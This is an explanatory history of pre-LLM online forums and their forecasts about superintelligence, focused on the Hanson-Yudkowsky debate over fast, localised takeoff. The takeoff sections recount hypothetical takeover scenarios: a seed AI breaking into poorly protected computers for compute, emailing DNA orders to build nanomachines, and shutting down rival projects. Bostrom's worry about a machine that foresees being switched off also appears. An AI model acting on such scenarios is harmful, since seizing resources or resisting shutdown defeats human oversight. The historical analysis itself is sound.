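# What online communities believed about AI futures before large language models, and what held up

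## Where people discussed superintelligence online, and how their forecasts can be judged

From the early 1990s, and most intensively between about 2005 and 2020, people on mailing lists, blogs and forums argued about when machines more intelligent than humans would arrive, how suddenly, who would build them and whether humanity would survive. Few of them worked in AI. For most of that time, nobody had built a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from huge quantities of text and that underlies today's leading AI systems. People reasoned instead from evolution, economic history and the falling price of computation. Much of what they wrote is still online with its date attached, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

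### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A program that could learn a paralegal's job one month and a chemist's the next would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, however well it plays. Older texts often call this "human-level AI". Pollsters needed a more exact definition, so the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The charity evaluator GiveWell reported in its briefing *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that many researchers saw a substantial chance of such machines within 10 to 40 years. A forecast like this, which gives a date or range of dates for AGI or a similar milestone, is called a timeline.

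Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including physics, persuasion, strategy and programming. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reprints a passage in which Daniel Dewey gives a common reason for thinking it possible. Dewey argued that physics and the theory of computation set limits on intelligence, but that human brains, and even whole societies of them, are probably nowhere near those limits.

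Recursive self-improvement is an AI improving its own design and so becoming better at improving it further. For example, a program that rewrites part of its own code and becomes a slightly better programmer can then find and make changes it missed the first time, and repeat the process. The idea is much older than the internet. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1951 that machines would probably overtake people once they could do their own programming. According to Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), by 1959 Good had described the runaway process he later named an "intelligence explosion".

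Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It would be fast if an AI matched its designers in March and far surpassed them by April, and slow if the same change took thirty years. Some writers say "hard" and "soft" instead, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge was already classifying scenarios that way in 1998. Vinge also popularised "the singularity", a looser term for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the upheaval that would follow.

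### Mailing lists, blogs and subreddits

The Extropians mailing list opened in 1991. It grew up around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow had started three years earlier to promote transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to escape ageing and the other limits of the human body and mind. Subscribers discussed AI, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and copying minds into computers, mostly from a libertarian point of view. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) called Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, the group's chief thinker. Bostrom, who came from the same community, wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were well ahead of anything in print.

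One subscriber, the self-taught AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, was nineteen when he announced a narrower list for people who meant to bring about the singularity. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) repeated complaints he had heard that the Extropians rarely discussed what to do now, had no resources to do it with, and wrote too many poor posts. He would vet every applicant, but was ready to relax the standards for "any random millionaire who thinks s/he 'might' be interested".

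SL4, the offshoot that lasted, began with an email on 6 February 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. This was a few months before the founding of Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). The name stands for Shock Level 4, Yudkowsky's label for the most disorienting ideas about future technology. A long-time member recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that the main topic was AGI, especially whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced questions over repeating the basics.

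In a thread from September 2005, for example, Michael Wilson, who had worked in commercial software, thought that the first AGI might well be the product of "one mad genius", perhaps with a team of implementers following instructions. Corwin (2005), in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, replied that nobody designs anything so complicated alone. Corwin gave the example of Google, whose two founders had the idea for the search engine, but other people designed the file system and computer clusters that made it work.

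In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of human judgement and how to correct them. An early version of the site listed 21 contributors, including Bostrom and several academic economists and philosophers. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the blog, and in late 2008 they debated takeoff there at length.

Yudkowsky's posts there were the basis for LessWrong, a community blog that opened in February and March 2009. Any member could publish on it and vote other members' contributions up or down. Its official subject was clear thinking, and Yudkowsky barred discussion of the singularity and AGI until the end of April 2009, according to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*. The subject returned after the ban ended. At its peak, sometime in 2011–13, the site drew over 15,000 page views a day, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. By then SL4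 had about a thousandth as much activity, and one of its members was proposing to shut it down.

Anyone could join in on Reddit, and the tone there was looser. r/singularity dates from 29 January 2008, according to *The Singularity*, an encyclopedia entry on the term as an internet meme. Its members shared news and speculation about AI, transhumanism and human enhancement. r/Futurology followed in 2011 and covered technology news of every kind. In 2014 it replaced r/technology among the default subreddits, which Reddit showed to visitors who had not chosen their own. The Daily Dot noted at the time that subreddits added to the defaults earlier had grown considerably, and r/Futurology later gained millions of subscribers. r/ControlProblem stayed far smaller and discussed only how to make sure that advanced AI benefits people instead of destroying them.

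Around 2013, many of LessWrong's prominent writers left to start their own blogs. On 13 February 2013, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and early LessWrong regular, opened Slate Star Codex, where he wrote about medicine, politics, statistics and occasionally AI. Tim Urban's Wait But Why, which also began in 2013, explained large subjects in long posts with stick-figure drawings. Its two essays on superintelligence, published in early 2015, reached many readers who had never heard of LessWrong.

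LessWrong meanwhile declined until some of its members said it was dead, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. A team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017 and rebuilt it. In 2018 the same team opened the Alignment Forum for technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Anyone could read it, but only approved members could post.

### Who took part

The best information about the participants comes from a survey that Alexander ran on LessWrong in 2011, which 1,090 people answered. Respondents were 89% male and 86% white, their median age was 25, and 43% were students. About a third gave computer science as their field, but only 43 (roughly 4%) were in AI. About a third were liberals, another third were libertarians, and a little over a quarter were socialists. Nearly a fifth had found the site through a Harry Potter fan fiction novel that Yudkowsky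 was publishing online in instalments.

Even here, more people chose an engineered pandemic (17.8%) than "unfriendly" AI (16.5%) as the catastrophe they feared most from a list.

Most of these people read far more than they wrote. Only 519 of them reported any karma, the site's running score of votes on a member's posts and comments, so as many as half may never have posted or commented. Fewer than a quarter said they had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's founding essays. A handful of prolific writers, chiefly Yudkowsky, Hanson and Alexander, produced most of the texts people still cite, and they disagreed with one another. Anyone who quotes one of them as the voice of "the community" is guessing at what about a thousand mostly silent people thought. It is even harder to tell what the subreddits' readers thought, because they used pseudonyms and came and went.

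### How ideas moved between the venues

Many of the same people posted in several of these venues. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists posts by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, on Extropians from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009. Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg were all Extropians before they contributed to Overcoming Bias. SL4 shared a chat server with the Extropians, and its organisers noted considerable overlap between the two rooms' users. Agreement between these venues is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it often came from the same few dozen people.

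Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments to a much larger audience. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and by 2001 was writing about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. LessWrong writers were citing the book as "forthcoming" two years before it appeared. Much of its content was already familiar to them, including the intelligence explosion and the difficulty of switching off a machine that has foreseen the attempt or of specifying human values exactly. The new element was a systematic treatment by an Oxford philosopher, published by a university press.

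The book drew a much larger response than anything on a mailing list could. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the academic journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. GiveWell singled it out for its detailed account of how people might lose control of advanced AI. *Timeline of AI safety* records a rise in mainstream attention to the subject in the same year, including from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

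The ideas then returned to the forums in their new form. Urban's essays relied heavily on Bostrom, and "the control problem" is Bostrom's phrase. Posts from after 2014 are therefore harder to use as evidence of what people had worked out for themselves. A Reddit user who predicted a fast takeoff in 2016 may have reached that view after reading just one of Urban's essays, rather than by considering the question carefully.

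### What survives

Almost nothing from the first years of the Extropians list is public. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a subscriber that no archive of the first five years existed. But in *Re: Nextropians*, More (1999) told Yudkowsky that More himself and a few others had kept practically everything. Those copies stayed private because, as Muehlhauser explains, the early subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions to themselves, and every one of them would have to give permission to publish.

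The public record therefore begins in 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or 256,000 messages over twenty years if the successor list is included. Most of the links in the messages no longer work.

Blog posts have lasted better than Reddit threads. They stay at fixed addresses under recognisable names, with the objections attached, and later writers link to them and collect them in books. Reddit threads disappear from view within days, and users delete their comments and abandon their accounts. Any history of these arguments therefore relies on blogs, although r/Futurology had by far the larger audience.

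People also distort the record by repeating the forecasts that turned out very right or very wrong and forgetting the hundreds of dull ones. In *A double feature on the Extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) went through the old messages and was surprised to find so much of today's debate about AI risk already there in 1996. But anyone who searches an archive of that size with today's debate in mind will find precursors to it. In 1995, seven Extropians, including the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, also estimated when self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids would arrive.

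### Judging a forecast

A forecast is easiest to check when it names an event, a date and a probability, such as "a 70% chance that a computer beats the world champion at Go by 2020". With enough such forecasts from one person, a grader can also measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The 2011 LessWrong questionnaire included a small calibration test. Respondents guessed the year in which Newton published the *Principia* and said how confident they were of being close. On average they were 34% confident, and 42% of them were right, so they were slightly underconfident as a group, although 29% of those who claimed complete certainty were wrong.

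Even predictions with dates can be hard to grade. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and best-known forecaster of the singularity, an accuracy of 7%. Members of LessWrong had also graded Kurzweil's predictions, and a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that the ones about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology. Several of the software predictions, such as glasses that caption speech in real time, had only recently come true, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have made them in 1999 just by extending the trends in speech recognition and machine translation. Other predictions come true after their deadline, and a strict grader marks these as false. Giving partial credit is also reasonable if the aim is to judge whether the forecaster saw where the technology was going, as long as everyone else's late predictions get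 the same treatment.

Most of what people wrote on the forums was much less definite. In September 1998 Hanson persuaded the Extropians to spend some days trying to pin down Vinge's claims about the singularity, but he eventually gave up. As far as he could tell, Vinge used the word to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman intelligence. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but he did not treat them as part of the concept and would not elaborate.

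Claims like these can still be put to a weaker test, which is to compare how surprising the outcome would have been to the holder of each view. In their exchange on SL4, Wilson and Corwin gave neither dates nor probabilities, and Wilson said only that a lone architect would be no surprise. But they still expected different outcomes. If the first AGI came from an organisation of thousands in which no single person understood the whole design, that would fit Corwin's view and count against Wilson's. If it came from one person's private design, that would count against Corwin's.

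The test ranks views but doesn't give them scores. Someone who never said anything definite will never be surprised, and deserves no credit for that. The test also fails if it relies on what people later remember expecting, so the grader has to work out which outcomes their writing at the time ruled out.

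## The case for a sudden leap by one small project

The boldest forecast from these forums was that a single AI project would produce something more powerful than the rest of the world, so quickly that nobody else could react. People called this FOOM, a takeoff lasting hours to weeks. Yudkowsky was its main advocate, and the idea shaped the Singularity Institute's plans for more than a decade.

Yudkowsky argued for a sudden leap by one small project at greatest length in his debates with Hanson, on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted both exchanges. Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky preferred qualitative predictions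 to numbers, but in 2011 he said there was "very strong reason" to expect an intelligence explosion confined to one place.

### Good's argument and the feedback loop

Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper. He argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. Good concluded that the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepted the idea but noted that much depends on the returns to greater intelligence. The process dies out if each gain in intelligence adds only slightly to the ability to find the next one, while further gains become much harder to find.

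Yudkowsky also thought that Good had set the starting point far too high. A machine would need to be good at designing AI but could be poor at other things, such as charming people. Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it can't write a research paper. Yudkowsky guessed that an explosion would take much more than an improved optimising compiler (a program that rewrites other programs to run faster) but significantly less than a fast artificial equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann. He and the Institute called such a first program a seed AI. It would begin less intelligent than a person but just capable enough to start redesigning itself.

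Recursive self-improvement could begin with an ordinary programming task, such as finding a better method of storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one before starting its next task. In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that nothing like this had happened before. Farming, writing and science made people far more productive, but farmers and scientists all had the same basic brain design. He compared the difference to spending the interest on a bond versus reinvesting it. If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the interest, the total received grows by $10 each year. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows exponentially.

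Reinvestment doesn't guarantee an explosion, though. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that split released neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The outcome depended on k, the average number of new splits each split caused. While k was below 1, the radiation rose a little and levelled off each time Fermi pulled the control rod out further. At k = 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. In an almost identical reactor with k = 0.9994, it would have levelled off again.

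The same arithmetic applies if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to k more. With k = 0.5, the total is two improvements, counting the first. With k = 0.9, the total is ten. With k above 1, the chain continues until some outside limit stops it.

None of the self-modifying programs of the time could keep improving themselves. If a programmer runs an optimising compiler on its own code, it becomes faster, perhaps by half, but no better at finding improvements, so another run achieves nothing. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected every self-improving AI either to "flatline" like these or to improve explosively, which he called going "FOOM". He argued that an AI would improve at a pace people could comfortably follow only if the rising difficulty of further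 improvements almost exactly offset its growing ability. He called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought it very narrow.

### A model of the loop

Yudkowsky wrote the loop as dy/dt = f(y), which says only that the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. A more specific version can illustrate how much turns on the details. Let I be an AI's capability, starting from 1, and let it grow at a rate of I to the power p, with time in years:

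dI/dt = I^p

The exponent p measures how strongly capability speeds up further improvement. If p is 0, being more capable doesn't help, and the AI gains one unit every year. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if p is 2, it improves four times as fast. Capability after t years is e^t when p is 1, and (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)) otherwise.

| p | Capability after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
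|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | – | – |

With p = 2, capability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability would become infinite at one year, which is impossible, so the formula must stop applying before then. Yudkowsky agreed that physics sets limits, but he thought they were so far above the human brain that they would make no practical difference.

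The middle rows of the table are the worrying ones. After one year, an AI with p = 0.5 has reached 2.25 and one with p = 1.1 has reached 2.9, and nobody could tell them apart with a rough test. By year ten, the first has reached 36 and the second has become infinite.

Nobody could measure p. No AI had ever kept improving itself for long enough to provide data, and human history only showed progress by researchers whose brains stayed the same. The value of p also depends on the unit of capability, and there was no agreed unit. If a different test measures the square root of I, the AI with p = 0.5 scores 6 after ten years instead of 36, and its progress is a straight line, as if p were 0. Also, p would probably change along the way. Yudkowsky didn't trust any equation to predict the course of a takeoff for a similar reason. He expected sudden jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and thought the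 loop would magnify every one of them.

Yudkowsky still saw some use for mathematics. In 2013 he proposed that each side write down the growth curves it assumed, then discard any that contradicted the record of evolution and technology. He expected this to give, at best, a few crude yes-or-no answers. His own answer on FOOM was yes, though he didn't claim to know how fast it would be.

### Bostrom's version

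The exponent p combines two effects. A more capable AI is a better researcher, but the remaining improvements may be harder to make. Bostrom separated these effects in *Superintelligence*. In his formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain requires.

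If optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and p is 1. If recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles, p is 2. If recalcitrance doubles along with intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and p is 0. Bostrom expected optimisation power to jump once the system was doing most of the work of improving itself, and he saw several ways recalcitrance could be low at that point. For example, the last missing piece of a design might suddenly make all the others useful.

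Bostrom divided takeoffs into three classes. A slow one takes decades or centuries, which gives governments time to argue, experiment and build new institutions. A moderate one takes months or years, long enough for people to notice and improvise. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, so only prior preparation can help. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely. He also argued that the length of the takeoff affects how many projects complete it. If the leading project is a few months ahead and its takeoff lasts a week, it will finish before the runner-up has begun.

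### What chimpanzees were supposed to show

Yudkowsky drew most of his evidence for large returns from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly five million years ago, a short time for evolution to build complex new machinery. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have almost exactly the same areas, though the human brain is about four times as large. Yet only humans do science and have traveled to the Moon. Natural selection produced this difference by keeping random changes that happened to work, so Yudkowsky expected an AI that understood its own design to do much better.

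He also saw no sign in the fossil record that progress became harder. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had from the much smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It didn't need a hundredfold increase in brain size either, which counted against the common objection that every modest gain in intelligence requires an enormous increase in computing power.

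Yudkowsky also drew evidence from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with less tissue. If extra thinking were of little use, the species would evolve a smaller brain to save energy. Human ancestors' brains kept growing, so better mental "software" must have made additional brain tissue more useful. He thought the same could happen in an AI, with better algorithms and additional processors each making the other more useful.

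A more speculative possibility was that general intelligence has a threshold. A system might work badly, or not at all, until the last part is in place, just as a phone number is useless if one digit is wrong. Yudkowsky called the evolutionary evidence for this only a light suggestion, because five million years of evolution also leaves room for a long series of smaller changes, each making the next more likely.

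The strongest objection Yudkowsky considered was that people outdo chimpanzees mainly because they can talk. Language lets billions of people accumulate knowledge over centuries, and a species can only begin doing that once. If so, making a mind more intelligent wouldn't produce another jump of the same size. Yudkowsky replied that people may be only barely able to share knowledge, since they exchange words slowly, while AIs might copy entire skills from one to another. But he accepted that the first 1% of that ability might have brought most of the benefit, and he did not claim to have settled the matter.

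### Ten insights and an old desktop

Large returns would favour a small group only if building the first AI didn't take a huge amount of work. Yudkowsky thought it wouldn't. He believed the main obstacle was a shortage of insights, by which he meant ideas that make a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did for physics. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, he estimated that AI researchers needed about ten more. He was sure the number was neither one nor a thousand, and doubted it was a hundred.

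He admitted that this was largely intuition. He counted the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect as one insight, then looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judged how many more of that size would fill the gaps. He also argued that the brain was simpler than Windows Vista, measured by the genetic data behind it. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it junk by his estimate, and its thirty thousand or so genes have to specify the whole body. He thought this left little room for a brain design based on a thousand deep principles.

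If ten ideas were all that AI still needed, a few exceptional researchers might find them before a large organisation did. Yudkowsky thought neither extra staff nor extra computers could replace such people. Hanson thought a mind's power came mostly from a vast amount of detailed knowledge, which no small team could assemble by itself.

Yudkowsky was just as optimistic about hardware. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. In a December 2008 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec had probably overestimated the computing power needed. He suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it.

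Yudkowsky's reason was that neurons are slow, firing at most a few hundred times a second. Anything the brain does in about a second must therefore take no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. He suspected that much of the brain's parallel processing only makes up for this limit. A desktop processor already ran two billion cycles a second, and a program that used it well could manage with far less machinery than the brain. He also took the mistakes people make in simple laboratory puzzles as a sign that the brain is poorly designed and leaves plenty of room for improvement.

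If Yudkowsky was right, the world had long had more than enough computers for AI and lacked only the software. Whoever found the insights needed to write it could use the hardware at once. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make all the changes it had already planned. It might rent many more machines, or break into poorly protected ones over the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also run on all the new machines.

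Yudkowsky added that an AI would have good reason to choose improvements that pay off quickly. An investment that grows 0.1% an hour, with the gains reinvested each time, returns more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold over the same period. An AI would therefore rewrite its code many times before building a chip factory. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human's would experience a year every 31 seconds.

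### Why the improvements would stay inside one project

Growth this rapid would not necessarily let a single project win. It might be spread across thousands of companies that buy and copy one another's improvements, which is roughly what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to share improvements, and he compared AI projects to species, which pass on genes only among themselves. In 2008 AI researchers usually wrote their own code and could not transfer what one program had learned into another with a different design. Even two copies of the same program might each form their own concept of an apple after seeing one, then store later knowledge in terms the other could not read. An AI that improved its own code could use the change immediately, but a differently built rival would have to work out whether the change was relevant and how to adapt it.

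He used the same comparison to explain why countries seldom pull far ahead of one another. China was growing faster than Australia because it could import knowledge that others had already produced, whereas chimpanzees could not import human genes and so fell further behind. In the exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that people would be in the chimpanzees' position even if AIs learned to trade improvements with one another, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

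Fast growth would keep rivals from catching up. Yudkowsky described a leading AI that is seven days ahead of its nearest competitor when its growth becomes very steep. By the time the competitor reaches the same point, the leader is a superintelligence and can shut it down. With faster growth, rivals have less time to copy the leader, so their ability to do so matters less. A project that expected such a lead would also have no reason to sell its discovery, since it could gain more by using it than any buyer could offer.

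The AI would still have to turn intelligence into physical power. In Yudkowsky's usual example, it learns to predict the shapes of proteins and emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, sometimes within 72 hours. It then uses the proteins to build microscopic machines that build better ones. After that, he thought, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the AI's goals.

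By 2013, Yudkowsky had conceded some ground to Hanson. Chess programs had improved faster after some of their developers began to publish their code, which persuaded him that a shared takeoff was not completely unthinkable. He also wrote that the intelligence explosion could begin at Google, a hedge fund, a university, a government or a small private group.

In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky was unusually clear about what should not happen if he was right. He did not expect an AI to improve itself until it matched a very intelligent person and then stop, or programmers to push one steadily past the most intelligent people without setting off an intelligence explosion. Nor did he expect a world of many specialised AIs that traded skills and only together could do everything people can do. An AI with humanlike ability only in biological research seemed to him as odd as an economy that could make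 toasters but not light bulbs. He allowed that programmers might bring an AI smoothly up to average human ability, though he said this would count somewhat against him.

### The plan to build it first

Yudkowsky did not always believe that a small team could succeed. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out to create a seed AI by 2010, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology, but he considered a mind "too complex to be developed by any one project". He therefore proposed starting an industry. Volunteers around the world would develop a free, open-source AI architecture, as they had with the Linux operating system. Businesses would adopt it to find errors in software and cut the cost of writing it. They would then provide money and programmers to improve the AI until a final project could turn it into a seed.

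Yudkowsky dropped this approach soon after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. According to a note added to the plan, a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, without open-source development. He explained that he understood the problem better and that it might need fewer resources than he had thought. The industry remained a fallback.

In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians how he hoped the day of the singularity would go. A future Institute borrows the world's spare computing power for a day. At nine in the morning, its seed AI gets past an old bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself, a change visible only on a screen in one room. By ten it controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement. There is "no time to panic" before the singularity arrives at two in the afternoon.

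In 2005, Wilson and Corwin discussed on SL4 how small such a team could be. Wilson, who favoured a single architect, had tried to design an AGI with other people and found that this did not work for anything complicated. Programmers can normally divide a large system into parts, and each needs to know only how their own part connects to the rest. Wilson thought an AGI could not be divided this way, and that its designer would find it extremely hard to explain to anyone else.

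Corwin answered that people who work alone get stuck, make conceptual mistakes and prefer the problems they find interesting, so several people would have to share the central work. But even he thought a team the size of a Microsoft division was neither necessary nor advisable. He left open whether a single company would be large enough to support the work.

The Institute expected to be slower than less careful projects because it wanted its AI to prove that each change to itself would preserve its goals before making the change. Other projects could skip this step. Yudkowsky called the delay a significant handicap, so the Institute needed a lead in research to make up for it. At the 2011 debate, he said that it would keep its most important insights private and that he hoped everyone else would publish theirs. When a listener asked whether the team in the basement would release nothing until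 it had the thing that was going to take over the world, Yudkowsky said that was right.

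## The case for gradual growth spread across the economy

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could make the world economy grow much faster than it ever had, but they disagreed about whether one small team could keep most of that growth for itself. Hanson opened his argument in November 2008 by asking readers of Overcoming Bias to judge the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, as a venture capitalist would.

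UberTool has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on improving them, then use the better versions to improve them again. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the important advances for its own tool developers. Eventually its costs will be so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. An investor should fund such a company even if its plan has only a tiny chance of working, but Hanson asked what would convince anyone that it had even that chance.

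Hanson thought the historical record was discouraging. Tools have always helped people make other tools, and sometimes a group of tools improves together very quickly, but these bursts usually end soon. By his count, only three in human history had a lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

### Engelbart's team

The closest real counterpart Hanson knew of was a team led by Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would make people better at solving problems, including how to build better tools, and his team spent years working on them. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared on-screen editing, decades before most people used any of them. In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked what odds it would have been reasonable to give at that point to the team taking over the world.

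Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. The team's tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much. He thought a useful tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

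One reader objected that Engelbart's plan had worked. The reader argued that civilisation as a whole was already improving its own tools at great speed, since nobody could design a modern computer chip without the previous generation of computers. Yudkowsky answered that people should keep the word "FOOM" for things that go very fast relative to themselves.

Yudkowsky's main reply, also on Overcoming Bias, was that Engelbart's tools didn't improve the most important part of the process. A word processor speeds up typing and editing, but the writer still has to work out the argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of the work spent on typing and editing, a hoped-for gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky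 agreed that an UberTool made of such tools would have failed. He thought the result would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over the work of the outside engineers.

### Knowledge and parts that others can copy

Hanson doubted that a mind would escape the problem so easily. He thought a mind's detailed knowledge, which he called its content, mattered more than its architecture, the general way it is organised. A team with a better learning method would still have to collect facts about drugs before its AI could practise medicine, and facts about contracts before it could practise law.

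Hanson called one of his posts "I Heart Cyc", after the project Lenat took up when he had finished with Eurisko. Since 1984, Lenat's staff had been entering everyday facts into Cyc by hand, hoping it would eventually have enough of them to learn the rest by reading. Hanson also told Yudkowsky that people's lead over chimpanzees was a one-time gain from sharing knowledge.

Whether one project could pull far ahead also depended on how much its rivals could copy. Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed what would affect the gap between the best firm and the others. The gap would be wider if success depended on a few crucial design choices, or if an advantage in one round carried over to the next. It would be narrower if firms bought parts from one another, if information leaked, or if they all followed the same technical standards.

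Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added several of his own. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this and the build-up of earlier advantages explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Much of his disagreement with Hanson was about these two factors. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and saw no reason for AIs to build up advantages faster than teams of people with tools.

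Hanson also expected AI designs to converge, as those of other technologies had. Early cars ran on steam, batteries or petrol, but within a few decades most manufacturers had settled on much the same layout and could buy tyres and spark plugs from the same suppliers. If AI designs converged too, one company might sell a vision system and another a store of medical knowledge, and both would work in many different AIs. Any successful firm would then enrich its suppliers too. Yudkowsky expected AIs to differ too much internally to share parts.

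### Earlier jumps in growth

The three exceptions in Hanson's history were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every thousand years after they began farming, and about every fifteen years after the industrial revolution. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times faster with farming and nearly 70 times faster again with industry. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In the debate, they argued over a doubling time of one month.

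Hanson was just as interested in who had gained from each jump as in the forecast itself. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors. The gaps between winners and losers were much smaller with farming and industry, mainly, Hanson thought, because information had become far easier to copy. He expected the trend to continue.

He also thought that neither change had started with a single brilliant idea. People took up farming when they had learned enough about plants and animals to live off the land around one place. He guessed that industry began when the economy had grown large enough to support networks of specialists. This kind of knowledge builds up across a whole population, so no inventor could have kept it secret.

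Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extrapolating from the wrong trend, since a self-improving AI would not be limited to an unchanging brain. He could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years if the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he saw no reason to expect a doubling time of one month if the innovation were an AI that rewrote its own code. He thought a single estimate for both would be far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the AI. Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over everything that might come next, and that neither of them had claimed full AGI would come first.

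### Ems

Hanson's own candidate for the next jump was the whole brain emulation, or em, a scanned human brain run as software. He told Gizmodo that a neuroscientist would first scan a particular person's brain in fine detail. Engineers would then build a computer model of its cells and connections, and if the model was good enough, it would think and talk as that person did. They could do this without knowing how intelligence works, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read. Hanson told The World Transformed that ems would be the biggest transformation of the next century and the likely route to broadly capable AI.

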